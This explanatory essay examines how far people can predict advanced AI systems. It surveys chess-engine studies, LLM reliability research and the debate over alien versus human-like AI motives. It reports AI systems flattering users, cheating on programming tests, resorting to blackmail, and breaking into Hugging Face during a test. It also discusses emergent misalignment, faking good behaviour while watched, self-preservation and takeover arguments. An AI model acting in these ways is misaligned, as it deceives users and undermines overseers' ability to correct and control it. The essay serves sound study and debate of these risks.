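It is also doubtful that anyone who makes the same decisions as the superintelligence must be equally smart. Someone could make the same decisions without becoming any smarter by running a copy of it, or by reading a plan that it had written down and always followed. Speed also matters, because a person who needed a year to work out what the AI would decide in a second might eventually get every decision right, but much too late to use them. This person is less capable than the AI, but only a lack of time prevents them from predicting it.

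With these qualifications, the conclusion is believable but modest. An unaided person cannot foresee, in time, every decision of a system that makes better decisions than they do. Yampolskiy accepts that people can use statistics to predict better than chance, and can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He says the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero could predict that their programs would try to win. He agrees with Arbital on all of this.

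He also suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, and offers the rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. Chess is a reason to be careful with this rule, because a wider gap may make the stronger player's moves more surprising but makes the result less so. In noughts and crosses, a wider gap makes no difference once both players know the strategy.

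Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". His proof doesn't establish this, though it may be true. To guarantee safety, developers would need to rule out harmful results, which doesn't require predicting each step. For example, a chess program that can only display moves on a screen won't delete anyone's files, whichever moves it chooses. The radio transmitter example shows that developers might be wrong about what a system can affect. But engineers can't be completely certain that a bridge is safe either, so the lack of a perfect guarantee doesn't distinguish superintelligence from other technology. The important questions are how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do.

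### Rice's theorem and programs without shortcuts

Yampolskiy supports his argument with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. He describes it as stating that no effective method can decide whether a program will exhibit a particular non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output. The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for *every possible* program, but it does not rule out knowing what some programs will do.

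For example, no method can tell for every program whether it will ever print 9,716. Suppose someone had such a method. For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P without printing anything and then, if P finishes, prints 9,716. By applying the method to the new program, they could find out whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for all programs.

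People can still understand particular programs. Anyone can see what a program will do if its only instruction is to print 9,716, and engineers can prove that a calculator's multiplication is correct. Developers can also choose to build only programs whose behaviour they know how to check, if they can find any that are useful enough.

Rice's theorem applies even to programs that are not intelligent at all, and it would limit a superintelligence trying to analyse every possible program just as it limits us. It therefore gives no special reason to think people can't predict systems smarter than themselves.

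The theorem also depends on there being programs that might run forever. Deep Blue had to choose a move before its time ran out, and a standard language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text. Someone can find out what such a system will do with a particular input by running it until it finishes. But no one can try every input, because there are far too many possible conversations. This is a serious practical obstacle to showing that a model will always behave well, but it doesn't come from Rice's theorem, and a better understanding of the model could reduce it.

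Yampolskiy also appeals to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. However, he also reports a study by Israeli and Goldenfeld of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some of these systems are predictable at a large scale, even though nobody can work out their exact behaviour without running them. They made these predictions by building a simpler system that reproduces the large-scale pattern and leaves out the detail.

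Predicting a more capable agent's overall behaviour without predicting its individual actions is like predicting who will win a chess game without predicting the moves. But people sometimes need to predict individual actions too. Whether an AI harms someone might depend on a single email, which a description of its overall behaviour would leave out.

Yampolskiy also quotes people who are more confident about prediction. Nick Bostrom doubted Vinge's claim of unpredictability, partly because a superintelligence's creators should be able to influence its values. Michael Nielsen called it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, since the laws of physics would at least rule out some possibilities. Neither claims that anyone could predict a superintelligence's individual actions, so both could be right even if Yampolskiy's proof is sound.

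### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People who cannot predict a superhuman system's decisions may still be able to understand them afterwards. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a good test because it became superhuman at chess without studying human games.

Some of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations the network developed during training. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the puzzle study, looked for concepts that people did not already have.

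The researchers first compared the internal activity of AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games. In two of the later layers, the activity varied in more independent ways on AlphaZero's games, which suggested that those games might contain ideas that the human games lacked.

To find those ideas, the researchers used the way AlphaZero plans. It explores many possible continuations of a game and prefers one of them. For each preferred continuation, they took an inferior one and looked for a list of numbers, *v*, such that at every step *t*

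*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻,

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activity during the preferred continuation and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity during the inferior one. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The formula therefore finds something that is more present in the better plan, such as active pieces. When a plan works by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs, which tends to leave most of them at zero and keeps the concept simple.

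They then discarded many candidates, keeping a concept only if examples of it helped another AI improve in similar positions and it contained information from AlphaZero's games that was missing from human games.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen away and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This reduces the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but only this plan keeps White's advantage.

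The four grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on such concepts, then studied examples with AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles. Before the lesson, the best of them matched AlphaZero 38% of the time. Afterwards, their scores ranged from 42% to 58%, so all four improved. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the program's plans.

The grandmasters got better at choosing AlphaZero's move in positions they had not seen before, so the result is evidence about prediction as well as understanding. Even the highest scorer still differed from the program on 42% of the final puzzles. Four people are too few to measure the effect precisely, and part of what they learned may have been to distrust the natural-looking move in any puzzle the researchers gave them.

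Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero plays differently from people partly because human players learn to expect certain ideas to matter in certain positions, while AlphaZero developed its own connections between positions and ideas, which makes it more flexible. AlphaZero's concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that break with traditional advice. If this is right, some superhuman play looked strange to experts because of how they had learned chess, even though they were capable of understanding it.

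We can't infer from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers deliberately selected teachable concepts. Chess also made the work easier, because its rules are fixed and a strong engine can check whether a move is good. The researchers had full access to the network and its search, and they could take as long as they needed. By contrast, Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, had to reply to move 37 by DeepMind's AlphaGo during the game. The move surprised both him and the commentators.

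## How well people predict the AI systems that exist

People choose what to ask a language model partly by guessing what it will get right. Researchers can check those guesses against the model's answers.

### What people infer from a few answers

Someone who sees a stranger solve a calculus problem can fairly safely assume that the stranger can add. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people draw such inferences about language models, and whether they are right. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in areas such as law, mathematics and literature.

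When the researchers paired questions at random, people usually didn't change their estimates. The revisions they did make followed patterns that BERT, a small language model, could learn. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT would tell them apart correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that they learn more from failures.

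Some of the inferences were badly wrong. Participants who saw a model correctly answer a question about David Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that it could recognise a clearly immoral act. But Llama 2 70B, which got the Hume question right, failed to pick the immoral act when choosing between stabbing someone and taking away a child's games for skipping school. It also kept track of the players' positions in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one.

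Vafa and colleagues point out that this can make a better model less useful. For example, one model might only do arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who realises the weaker model can only do arithmetic will use it only for arithmetic, and all its answers will be right. If the same user assumes the stronger model can do all mathematics and asks it equally often about each of the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

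To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them using the score

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

averaged over many pairs of questions and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is a person's confidence that it will, as estimated by BERT, and *α* is the weight given to wrong answers. An *α* of 1 suits someone who will use the model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. On that setting GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. An *α* of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, and there GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379.

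The differences at the cautious setting were small, since the best model scored only 0.392. They don't necessarily mean that GPT-4's abilities were more oddly distributed than those of other models. When *α* is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. People have more reason to be confident in a model that is usually right, including about the questions it will get wrong. The participants didn't know which model they were judging, so they couldn't use anything they had heard about it. Still, a few good answers from a strong model are a poor basis for trusting it when a mistake would be serious.

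### Failing at easy tasks

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked whether people could at least rely on models for easy tasks. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks included adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions and reformatting information. They rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail at it.

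With few exceptions, the harder people expected an item to be, the less often models got it right. But the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough that a user could rely on the models to be correct. They describe a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeeds when the same sum is written with a plus sign. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right on any task, after allowing for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions.

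The way models failed had also changed. Early models often produced something that was not an answer, so users could at least see that the model had failed. Models trained to follow instructions gave many more wrong answers that looked sensible, and GPT-4 almost never declined to answer. In a second study, people checked the models' outputs and often accepted wrong ones. Their checking was reliable enough only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

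All of these models are now old, and the study left out models that use long chains of thought. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, and the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. These examples show that the problem did not disappear, but not how common it is.

More recent evidence suggests that models can be unreliable even when they are highly accurate. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of medical assessment, ran twelve models three times each on the same work. Most were highly accurate whenever they finished it, but several did excellent work on one run and failed outright on another, so someone who had tried them only once could have been badly misled.

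### Predicting from measured abilities

A model's average score on a test doesn't help much with predicting its next answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but that figure alone doesn't show which problems it got wrong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict answers better by measuring each question's demands and each model's abilities on the same scales.

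They used 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people think, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to complete it. Written instructions explain how to score a question on each scale from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away might score 4 for working out what other people think and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

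GPT-4o applied these instructions to 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. On a sample of the questions, its scores agreed well with the consensus scores of five people. To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers took the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other, and plotted how often the model succeeded at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time.

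Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the final version of the paper in *Nature*, give an example of why this helps. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, demands only 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and the model gets 90.5% of the test right. The hard version of a test based on Olympiad mathematics has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model gets 13.3%. These results would seem contradictory to someone who knew only that both tests measure mathematical reasoning.

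For actual forecasts, the researchers trained a simple statistical program on each model's record. It takes a question's 18 demands, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the model will succeed. They judged it by how often it would give a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Across 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the figures were:

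- 84% for new questions from familiar tasks
- 81% for tasks the program had not been trained on
- 75% for entire tests it had not been trained on

Guessing would score 50%, and so would predicting the model's average accuracy for every question. A version of Llama trained to forecast success directly from the questions' wording did as well as the simpler program on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 79% on new tasks and much further on new tests. It needed 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model it forecast, while the simpler program needed four seconds on an ordinary processor once GPT-4o had scored the questions. On average, the simpler program's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new tests.

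Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from the comparison above, where the score for GPT-4o was 88% on familiar tasks and 85% on new ones. The score is not the share of forecasts that were correct.

These results are encouraging for prediction because the method uses concepts that people understand but measures the model's own limits, rather than assuming that it fails where people would. They may not extend to stronger systems, for two reasons. First, on entirely new tests, the forecasts got worse mainly for reasoning models, which have since become standard. The researchers think this is partly because they had too few questions hard enough to show where the best models fail. Second, the method forecasts whether an answer will be correct, so it gives little help in predicting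 what a model will do when there is no correct answer, or when it pursues something its users don't want.

### Bad code and bad character

In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model began to express hostility towards people, and its answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society also changed. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A test of the model's ability would not have predicted it, and someone who thought that training teaches a model only the task it is trained on would have expected the model just to write worse code.

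According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. An affected model can still refuse a directly harmful request, so a developer who tested only for refusals might conclude that nothing had changed.

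The explanation researchers offered afterwards depends on human character types. Insecure code and dangerous medical advice share almost no words or subject matter, but the same sort of person would give either to someone who had asked for help. Under Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, training on either makes the assistant more like that sort of person in general.

Explaining a known result this way is much easier than forecasting an unknown one. A person who writes insecure code might be malicious, but might also be lazy, badly taught or in a hurry. Before the experiment, someone using the same theory could have predicted a sloppy but well-meaning assistant. The later experiments are a fairer test, because anyone who knew about the insecure code result and accepted the character explanation had good reason to expect that training on harmful medical advice would have a similar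 effect, and it did.

The effect may also have a less psychological explanation. Researchers were able to produce it with a very small adjustment to the network, which detects one pattern of internal activity and adds another in response. We would expect this if training had strengthened a single trait. But the trait could be something cruder than a character, such as a general tendency to give harmful answers, which readers interpret as malice because they would in a person.

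Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions bringing out much worse answers than others. They could predict some of this variation from the network's internal activity on the test questions, measured before the narrow training. A developer with access to the network might therefore be able to estimate in advance where the damage will appear, instead of only explaining it afterwards, but would still need to know what kind of damage to look for.

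### Consistent errors and random ones

Even a good account of an AI's character or abilities won't predict its mistakes if they are partly random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random by giving them the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

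For example, suppose two models answer the same ten multiple-choice questions many times, with four options per question, and both are right 90% of the time. The steady model always gets the same nine questions right and always chooses the same wrong option on the tenth. All of its error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. The erratic model is right 90% of the time on every question and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If we write each answer as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, a mistake has a squared error of 2, so the erratic model's average squared error is 0.2. Its average answer is nearly correct, so its squared bias is only about 0.013. The remaining 0.187 is variance, so the model's incoherence is about 0.93.

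Someone who has seen the steady model's answers can predict all of them next time. With the erratic model, they can predict that about one answer in ten will be wrong, but not which ones.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on the questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions tended to be harder, but the pattern also appeared across attempts at the same question, where difficulty was constant. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

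Asking a model to think for longer, however, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A long chain of thought may therefore be a sign that an attempt is going badly, as it seemed to be with the grid puzzles that Wang reanalysed, rather than the reason it goes badly.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed as inconsistent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

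People can be confident that a stronger chess player will win only if the player consistently tries to win. If a capable AI's failures are largely random, people can't use its goal to predict when it will fail or what it will do when it fails. Hägele and colleagues expect such failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. People can often forecast the rate of accidents without being able to forecast any particular one.

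Random errors are in some ways easier to reduce than systematic ones. When researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A user can also ask the same question several times to see how much the answers vary. Neither method helps much once an agent has deleted a file or sent an email.

The results are weaker evidence about superintelligence. The largest Qwen3 model in the comparison had 32 billion parameters, and Hägele and colleagues did not test why incoherence grows. Most of the tasks had known correct answers, which the researchers needed to measure bias. They think the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted reasonably well. They worry that if developers accidentally reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more consistently, so that bias makes up most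 of the error. That kind of mistake would be more dangerous until someone discovered it, and easier to predict afterward.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the evaluation organisation METR investigated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traced the attack to an attempt to understand how the test was scored, a motive familiar to anyone who has taken an exam. People had not foreseen that the agents would act on this motive by breaking into Hugging Face, and one of the investigators wrote about it in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

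## What could ground predictions about much more capable systems

Researchers predict what current models will do mostly by observing them and assuming that they will act similarly in similar situations. Nobody has observed a system far more capable than any human. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggested three other grounds for predicting what such a system would pursue. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a particular goal. It may have inherited its motives from a human mind. Or it may pursue things useful for almost any goal, such as resources.

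He needed these grounds because he also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. An extremely intelligent AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. If this is right, an AI's intelligence gives people little idea of what it wants. But the thesis is about which minds could exist, and people predicting a particular AI can also use what they know about its origins.

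### What the designers intended

If developers can make an AI reliably pursue a goal they choose, people can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will be more resourceful the more intelligent it is. Bostrom points out that they could predict this before the AI existed, just from knowing who would build it and why. As with Deep Blue, they could predict the result without being able to predict how the AI would achieve it.

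All of this depends on the developers succeeding, which is less certain with a language model because nobody writes its aims into it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

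S.K., a commenter on the forum LessWrong, notes that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users, although this clearly violated OpenAI's published rules for its models. S.K. blames training that rewarded flattery. Someone who knew what the training rewarded might have predicted this behaviour, but a prediction based on the rules would have been wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even knowing what training rewards is not enough to predict how a system will behave. They compare training to evolution, which favoured humans who had more children, yet humans invented contraception. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize and say their critics think its work will destroy the world, reject this comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that evolution could shape behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns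 during their life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a network. They therefore consider training more like upbringing. A child who grows up in a culture that universally regards lending money at interest as immoral will very probably come to think so too.

S.K. replies that this doesn't work for extramarital sex. Both examples are fair, because upbringing may predict what people consider wrong better than it predicts what they do when tempted. People would need to predict what a powerful AI would do.

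### What an AI could inherit from people

Bostrom's example of inheritance is a whole brain emulation, which might have the same motives as the person it was copied from and keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent. Knowing those motives would allow far more detailed predictions than knowing a single goal. For example, the person's friends could guess which promises the emulation would keep and what would make it angry. But Bostrom warns that copying, running or enhancing the emulation could corrupt its values.

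In 2012 he expected other kinds of AI to be less like us than aliens would be. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury and its offspring, but an AI need not care about any of them. He also thought it would be easier to build an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi than one with human-like values. Language models have made this less obvious, because their developers first train them on an enormous amount of human writing.

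Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, explains why that starting point might matter. Evolution couldn't have made early humans want to spread their genes, because early humans had no concept of genes. But a language model learns what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" before its developers train it to be honest and helpful. Carlsmith thinks that having these concepts so early makes the model's motives more likely to involve them, though the model might still understand honesty without caring about it.

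Carlsmith calls a motive human-like if it uses human concepts, even if no human has it. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would have a human-like motive, provided it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do. An AI could therefore inherit all of our concepts and still want something that no person has ever wanted.

Developers might also try to pass on human motives deliberately. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers basing an AI's motives on people's innate social and moral drives. It argues that if humans are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably are too. But it says no one yet knows how to write code that would produce such motives.

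### Human-like steps and human-like motives

An AI could also inherit people's ways of reasoning without their motives. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He plans as well as other people do, and in the same way, but he will willingly book an operation without anaesthetic for next Tuesday and regret it when the day comes. Someone who knew how he reasoned, but not about this indifference, would be baffled by that choice.

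An auditor might go through a company's accounts in the same order as an embezzler and notice the same weaknesses, but report them instead of exploiting them.

An AI could also have familiar motives even if its reasoning were unfamiliar. Suppose one wanted to protect a child as much as a loving parent does, but made its decisions by comparing millions of plans in a notation nobody could read. People could confidently predict that it would pull the child out of the way of a car, but they would have much more trouble predicting which school it would choose.

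If an AI thinks in human-like steps, that mainly helps people predict what it will notice, what it will find hard and where it will go wrong. To predict what it will use its abilities for, people need to know its motives. Most of the experiments comparing models with people concern answers, errors and effort, so they are weak evidence about what a much more capable model would try to achieve.

An AI with human motives might still not be safe. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, and the developers of a faulty AI would want to be able to shut it down or change its values. S.K. argues that if AIs had human drives, making them safe could be as hard as it would have been to stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay expects that a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, probably for selfish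 reasons.

Predicting behaviour from human motives would also be harder in such a case. Nearly everything we know about how people behave comes from people whom others could resist or punish. Someone who has always been considerate may be so by nature, or because they would otherwise have lost their friends. We can't fully tell which from their past behaviour, but the two explanations would lead to very different predictions about how they would act if they no longer needed anyone.

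### The argument from alien motives

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would inherit human motives at all. Carlsmith reconstructs their main argument like this:

1. Anything like current methods will produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What these AIs want most is a world that humans would consider basically worthless.
3. Superintelligent AIs of this kind could get what they want most, because they could take over the world and then reshape it.
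4. Therefore, if people build superintelligent AIs with anything like current methods, the AIs will take over and create a world that is basically worthless to humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict, yet they are sure that people would not survive an AI that acted on them.

Carlsmith is unsure whether AIs will have alien drives. He cites the early influence of human concepts, and the fact that fairly simple training has produced models that behave well in many situations they were not trained on. He thinks people who treat the unstable behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that AI is hard to align should also take into account the lack of more cases like it. When models did deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly had recognisable aims, such as finishing a task or staying helpful. The OpenAI agents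 that attacked Hugging Face after he wrote the essay seem to fit this pattern.

He still finds the claim plausible. The odd chains of thought that Apollo Research and OpenAI published give him a "fairly creepy" impression of an alien mind, though he says it is unclear how to interpret them.

The claim that alien drives lead to a worthless world rests on the older idea that human values are fragile. If an AI's values differed even slightly from ours and it pursued them as hard as possible, the result might contain almost nothing we care about. For example, an AI that valued everything people value except variety might fill the universe with copies of the same good experience. Carlsmith accepts this for AIs that optimise the long-term future without limit, but points out that the usual reasons for believing it also apply to small differences between one human and another, so they are not specific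 to alien minds.

Carlsmith also questions whether an AI that could take over would do so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over but doesn't establish that this reason will outweigh its reasons not to. The AI might object to the methods required, fear the consequences of failing, or be fairly satisfied with what it already has. Most people would like more money, but few rob banks. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, which may be wrong for systems only somewhat more capable than today's.

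Kraus also argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies and biology laboratories could improve their security, and cheap language models could monitor a more capable AI for signs of malice.

### Why strange behaviour need not be dangerous

Carlsmith's main reply holds whether or not AIs have alien drives. If they do, they will behave oddly in some situations unlike those in their training. But a catastrophe requires an AI to seek power in a situation where it could succeed. An AI that responded to such a situation by writing nonsense would be useless, but it wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly show that an AI's good behaviour will not extend perfectly to every situation, which is a much weaker claim than they need.

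Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers. Some altered photographs fool classifiers but not people, which suggests that classifiers don't recognise cats the way people do. Classifiers can still be reliable enough to use on new photographs. Choosing an action that fits a user's instructions may be similar to choosing a picture that contains a cat. If so, an AI with an alien idea of following instructions might still follow them in the cases that matter. Carlsmith accepts that people should demand far more reliability from an AI that could destroy the world than from one that sorts pictures.

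He makes the same point with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every test but differs from it in some other cases. An AI that cared about schmonesty might still be honest whenever it mattered. Even two honest people, Bob and Sally, would disagree about whether some far-fetched action was honest, and that isn't a good reason to expect Bob to lie when Sally wouldn't. But the more an AI's concept differs from ours, the less confidently we can use ours to predict what the AI will do.

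A serious objection is that classifiers usually just label the photographs they are given, whereas a capable planner searches for the actions that best serve its goal. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but passes an AI's slightly mistaken test of honesty. An AI that considers ten plans will almost never find such a plan, but one that considers ten million will find about ten, and it will tend to choose one of them if they are especially effective. Rare flaws that testers would probably never see could therefore determine what a powerful AI does.

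Carlsmith answers by distinguishing between recognising a cat in an unusual photograph and creating the most cat-like image possible. The second task depends far more on getting the concept of a cat exactly right. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available. He hopes that AIs will rule out seizing power in the same way. He adds that even if an AI did look for the most schmonest action possible, the result might be strange but would not obviously involve taking over the world.

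This answer works best for an AI with no other strong goal. If the AI is also trying to make as much money as possible over ten years, it has a reason to look for harmful plans that its filter fails to reject. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which writers on AI safety call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". For example, an AI that refuses to lie may find a way to mislead people that doesn't quite count as lying. He points out that this could happen even if the AI's idea of lying matched ours exactly, so making its concepts more human wouldn't solve the problem.

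The comparison with classifiers also leaves out deception, because a classifier doesn't fake good performance during testing. A reader of Carlsmith's essay points out that an AI interested only in reward would behave well while people could control it, so it would be no surprise if it stopped once they couldn't. Carlsmith agrees that developers would have to rule out such deception first. He still regards relying on a superintelligence with alien motives as extremely dangerous, and wants researchers to find an alternative.

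### Are the drives alien or human?

Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what current models' bad behaviour is evidence for. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour that they say look just like what their theory of alien drives predicts. These include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human, since people blackmail and cheat, and Hitler was himself a person. They add that most chatbots, like most people, rarely behave this badly.

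S.K. mentions behaviour that is harder to find in people, such as a GPT-4o persona that was obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit. S.K. also says that xAI had apparently instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to that instruction by playing a robotic Hitler, as Grok did.

Whether Grok's behaviour was human therefore depends on whether we consider what it said or what prompted it. Antisemitism is sadly familiar in humans, but knowing about human antisemites would not have helped anyone predict that this instruction would make Grok express it.

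Barnett and colleagues object more broadly that no evidence could count against the alien drives theory. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a hostile AI as evidence for the theory, and they say that a friendly AI was trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. The coworker could be, but the suspicion is unreasonable without specific evidence of a plot.

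The comparison assumes part of what it is meant to prove. We trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, who very rarely poison their colleagues. The two sides disagree about whether we can rely on similar knowledge about AIs.

Some replies to the essay defend arguing without direct evidence. One reader says certain dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so people have to reason about them in advance. S.K. adds that no existing AI could survive without humans, so it would gain nothing by destroying them. If so, the fact that current models rarely plot against humanity is weak evidence that more capable ones would not. For the same reason, that fact doesn't support the alien drives theory either.

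The theory that AIs have human drives is also hard to refute, because people have already done almost every kind of bad thing an AI might do. Both theories would be more useful if their supporters said in advance what they expected. Supporters of the alien-drives theory could predict that, as AIs get more real opportunities to misbehave, they will increasingly do so for purposes nobody recognises. Supporters of the human-drives theory could predict that AIs will keep cheating, flattering users and protecting themselves for reasons people understand.

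### Means that serve almost any goal

Bostrom's remaining ground for prediction is what he calls instrumental convergence. He argues that intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to preserve themselves, keep their goals from changing, improve their own thinking, and acquire better technology and more resources, because doing so helps with most goals. He gives the example of predicting that a stranger will file a tax return. People can predict this without knowing what she wants from life, because avoiding trouble with the tax authorities helps with most plans. The argument applies even if an AI doesn't resemble people and its designers fail to build what they intended.

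Even a modest goal could lead an AI to keep acquiring resources. An AI that only had to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to check that it really had made 32, as long as the extra checks didn't mean giving up anything it cared about. Bostrom thinks that predicting an agent's behaviour from what would help it achieve its goals works better the more intelligent the agent is, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help.

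The predictions lack detail because they cover what an AI will try to get but not how. IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, says in an article that the thesis makes superintelligent AIs "slightly more predictable". Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent with good advisers may not need to become smarter itself. Software that can easily copy itself may not care whether any particular copy survives, as long as some copy keeps pursuing its goal. An agent may even change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

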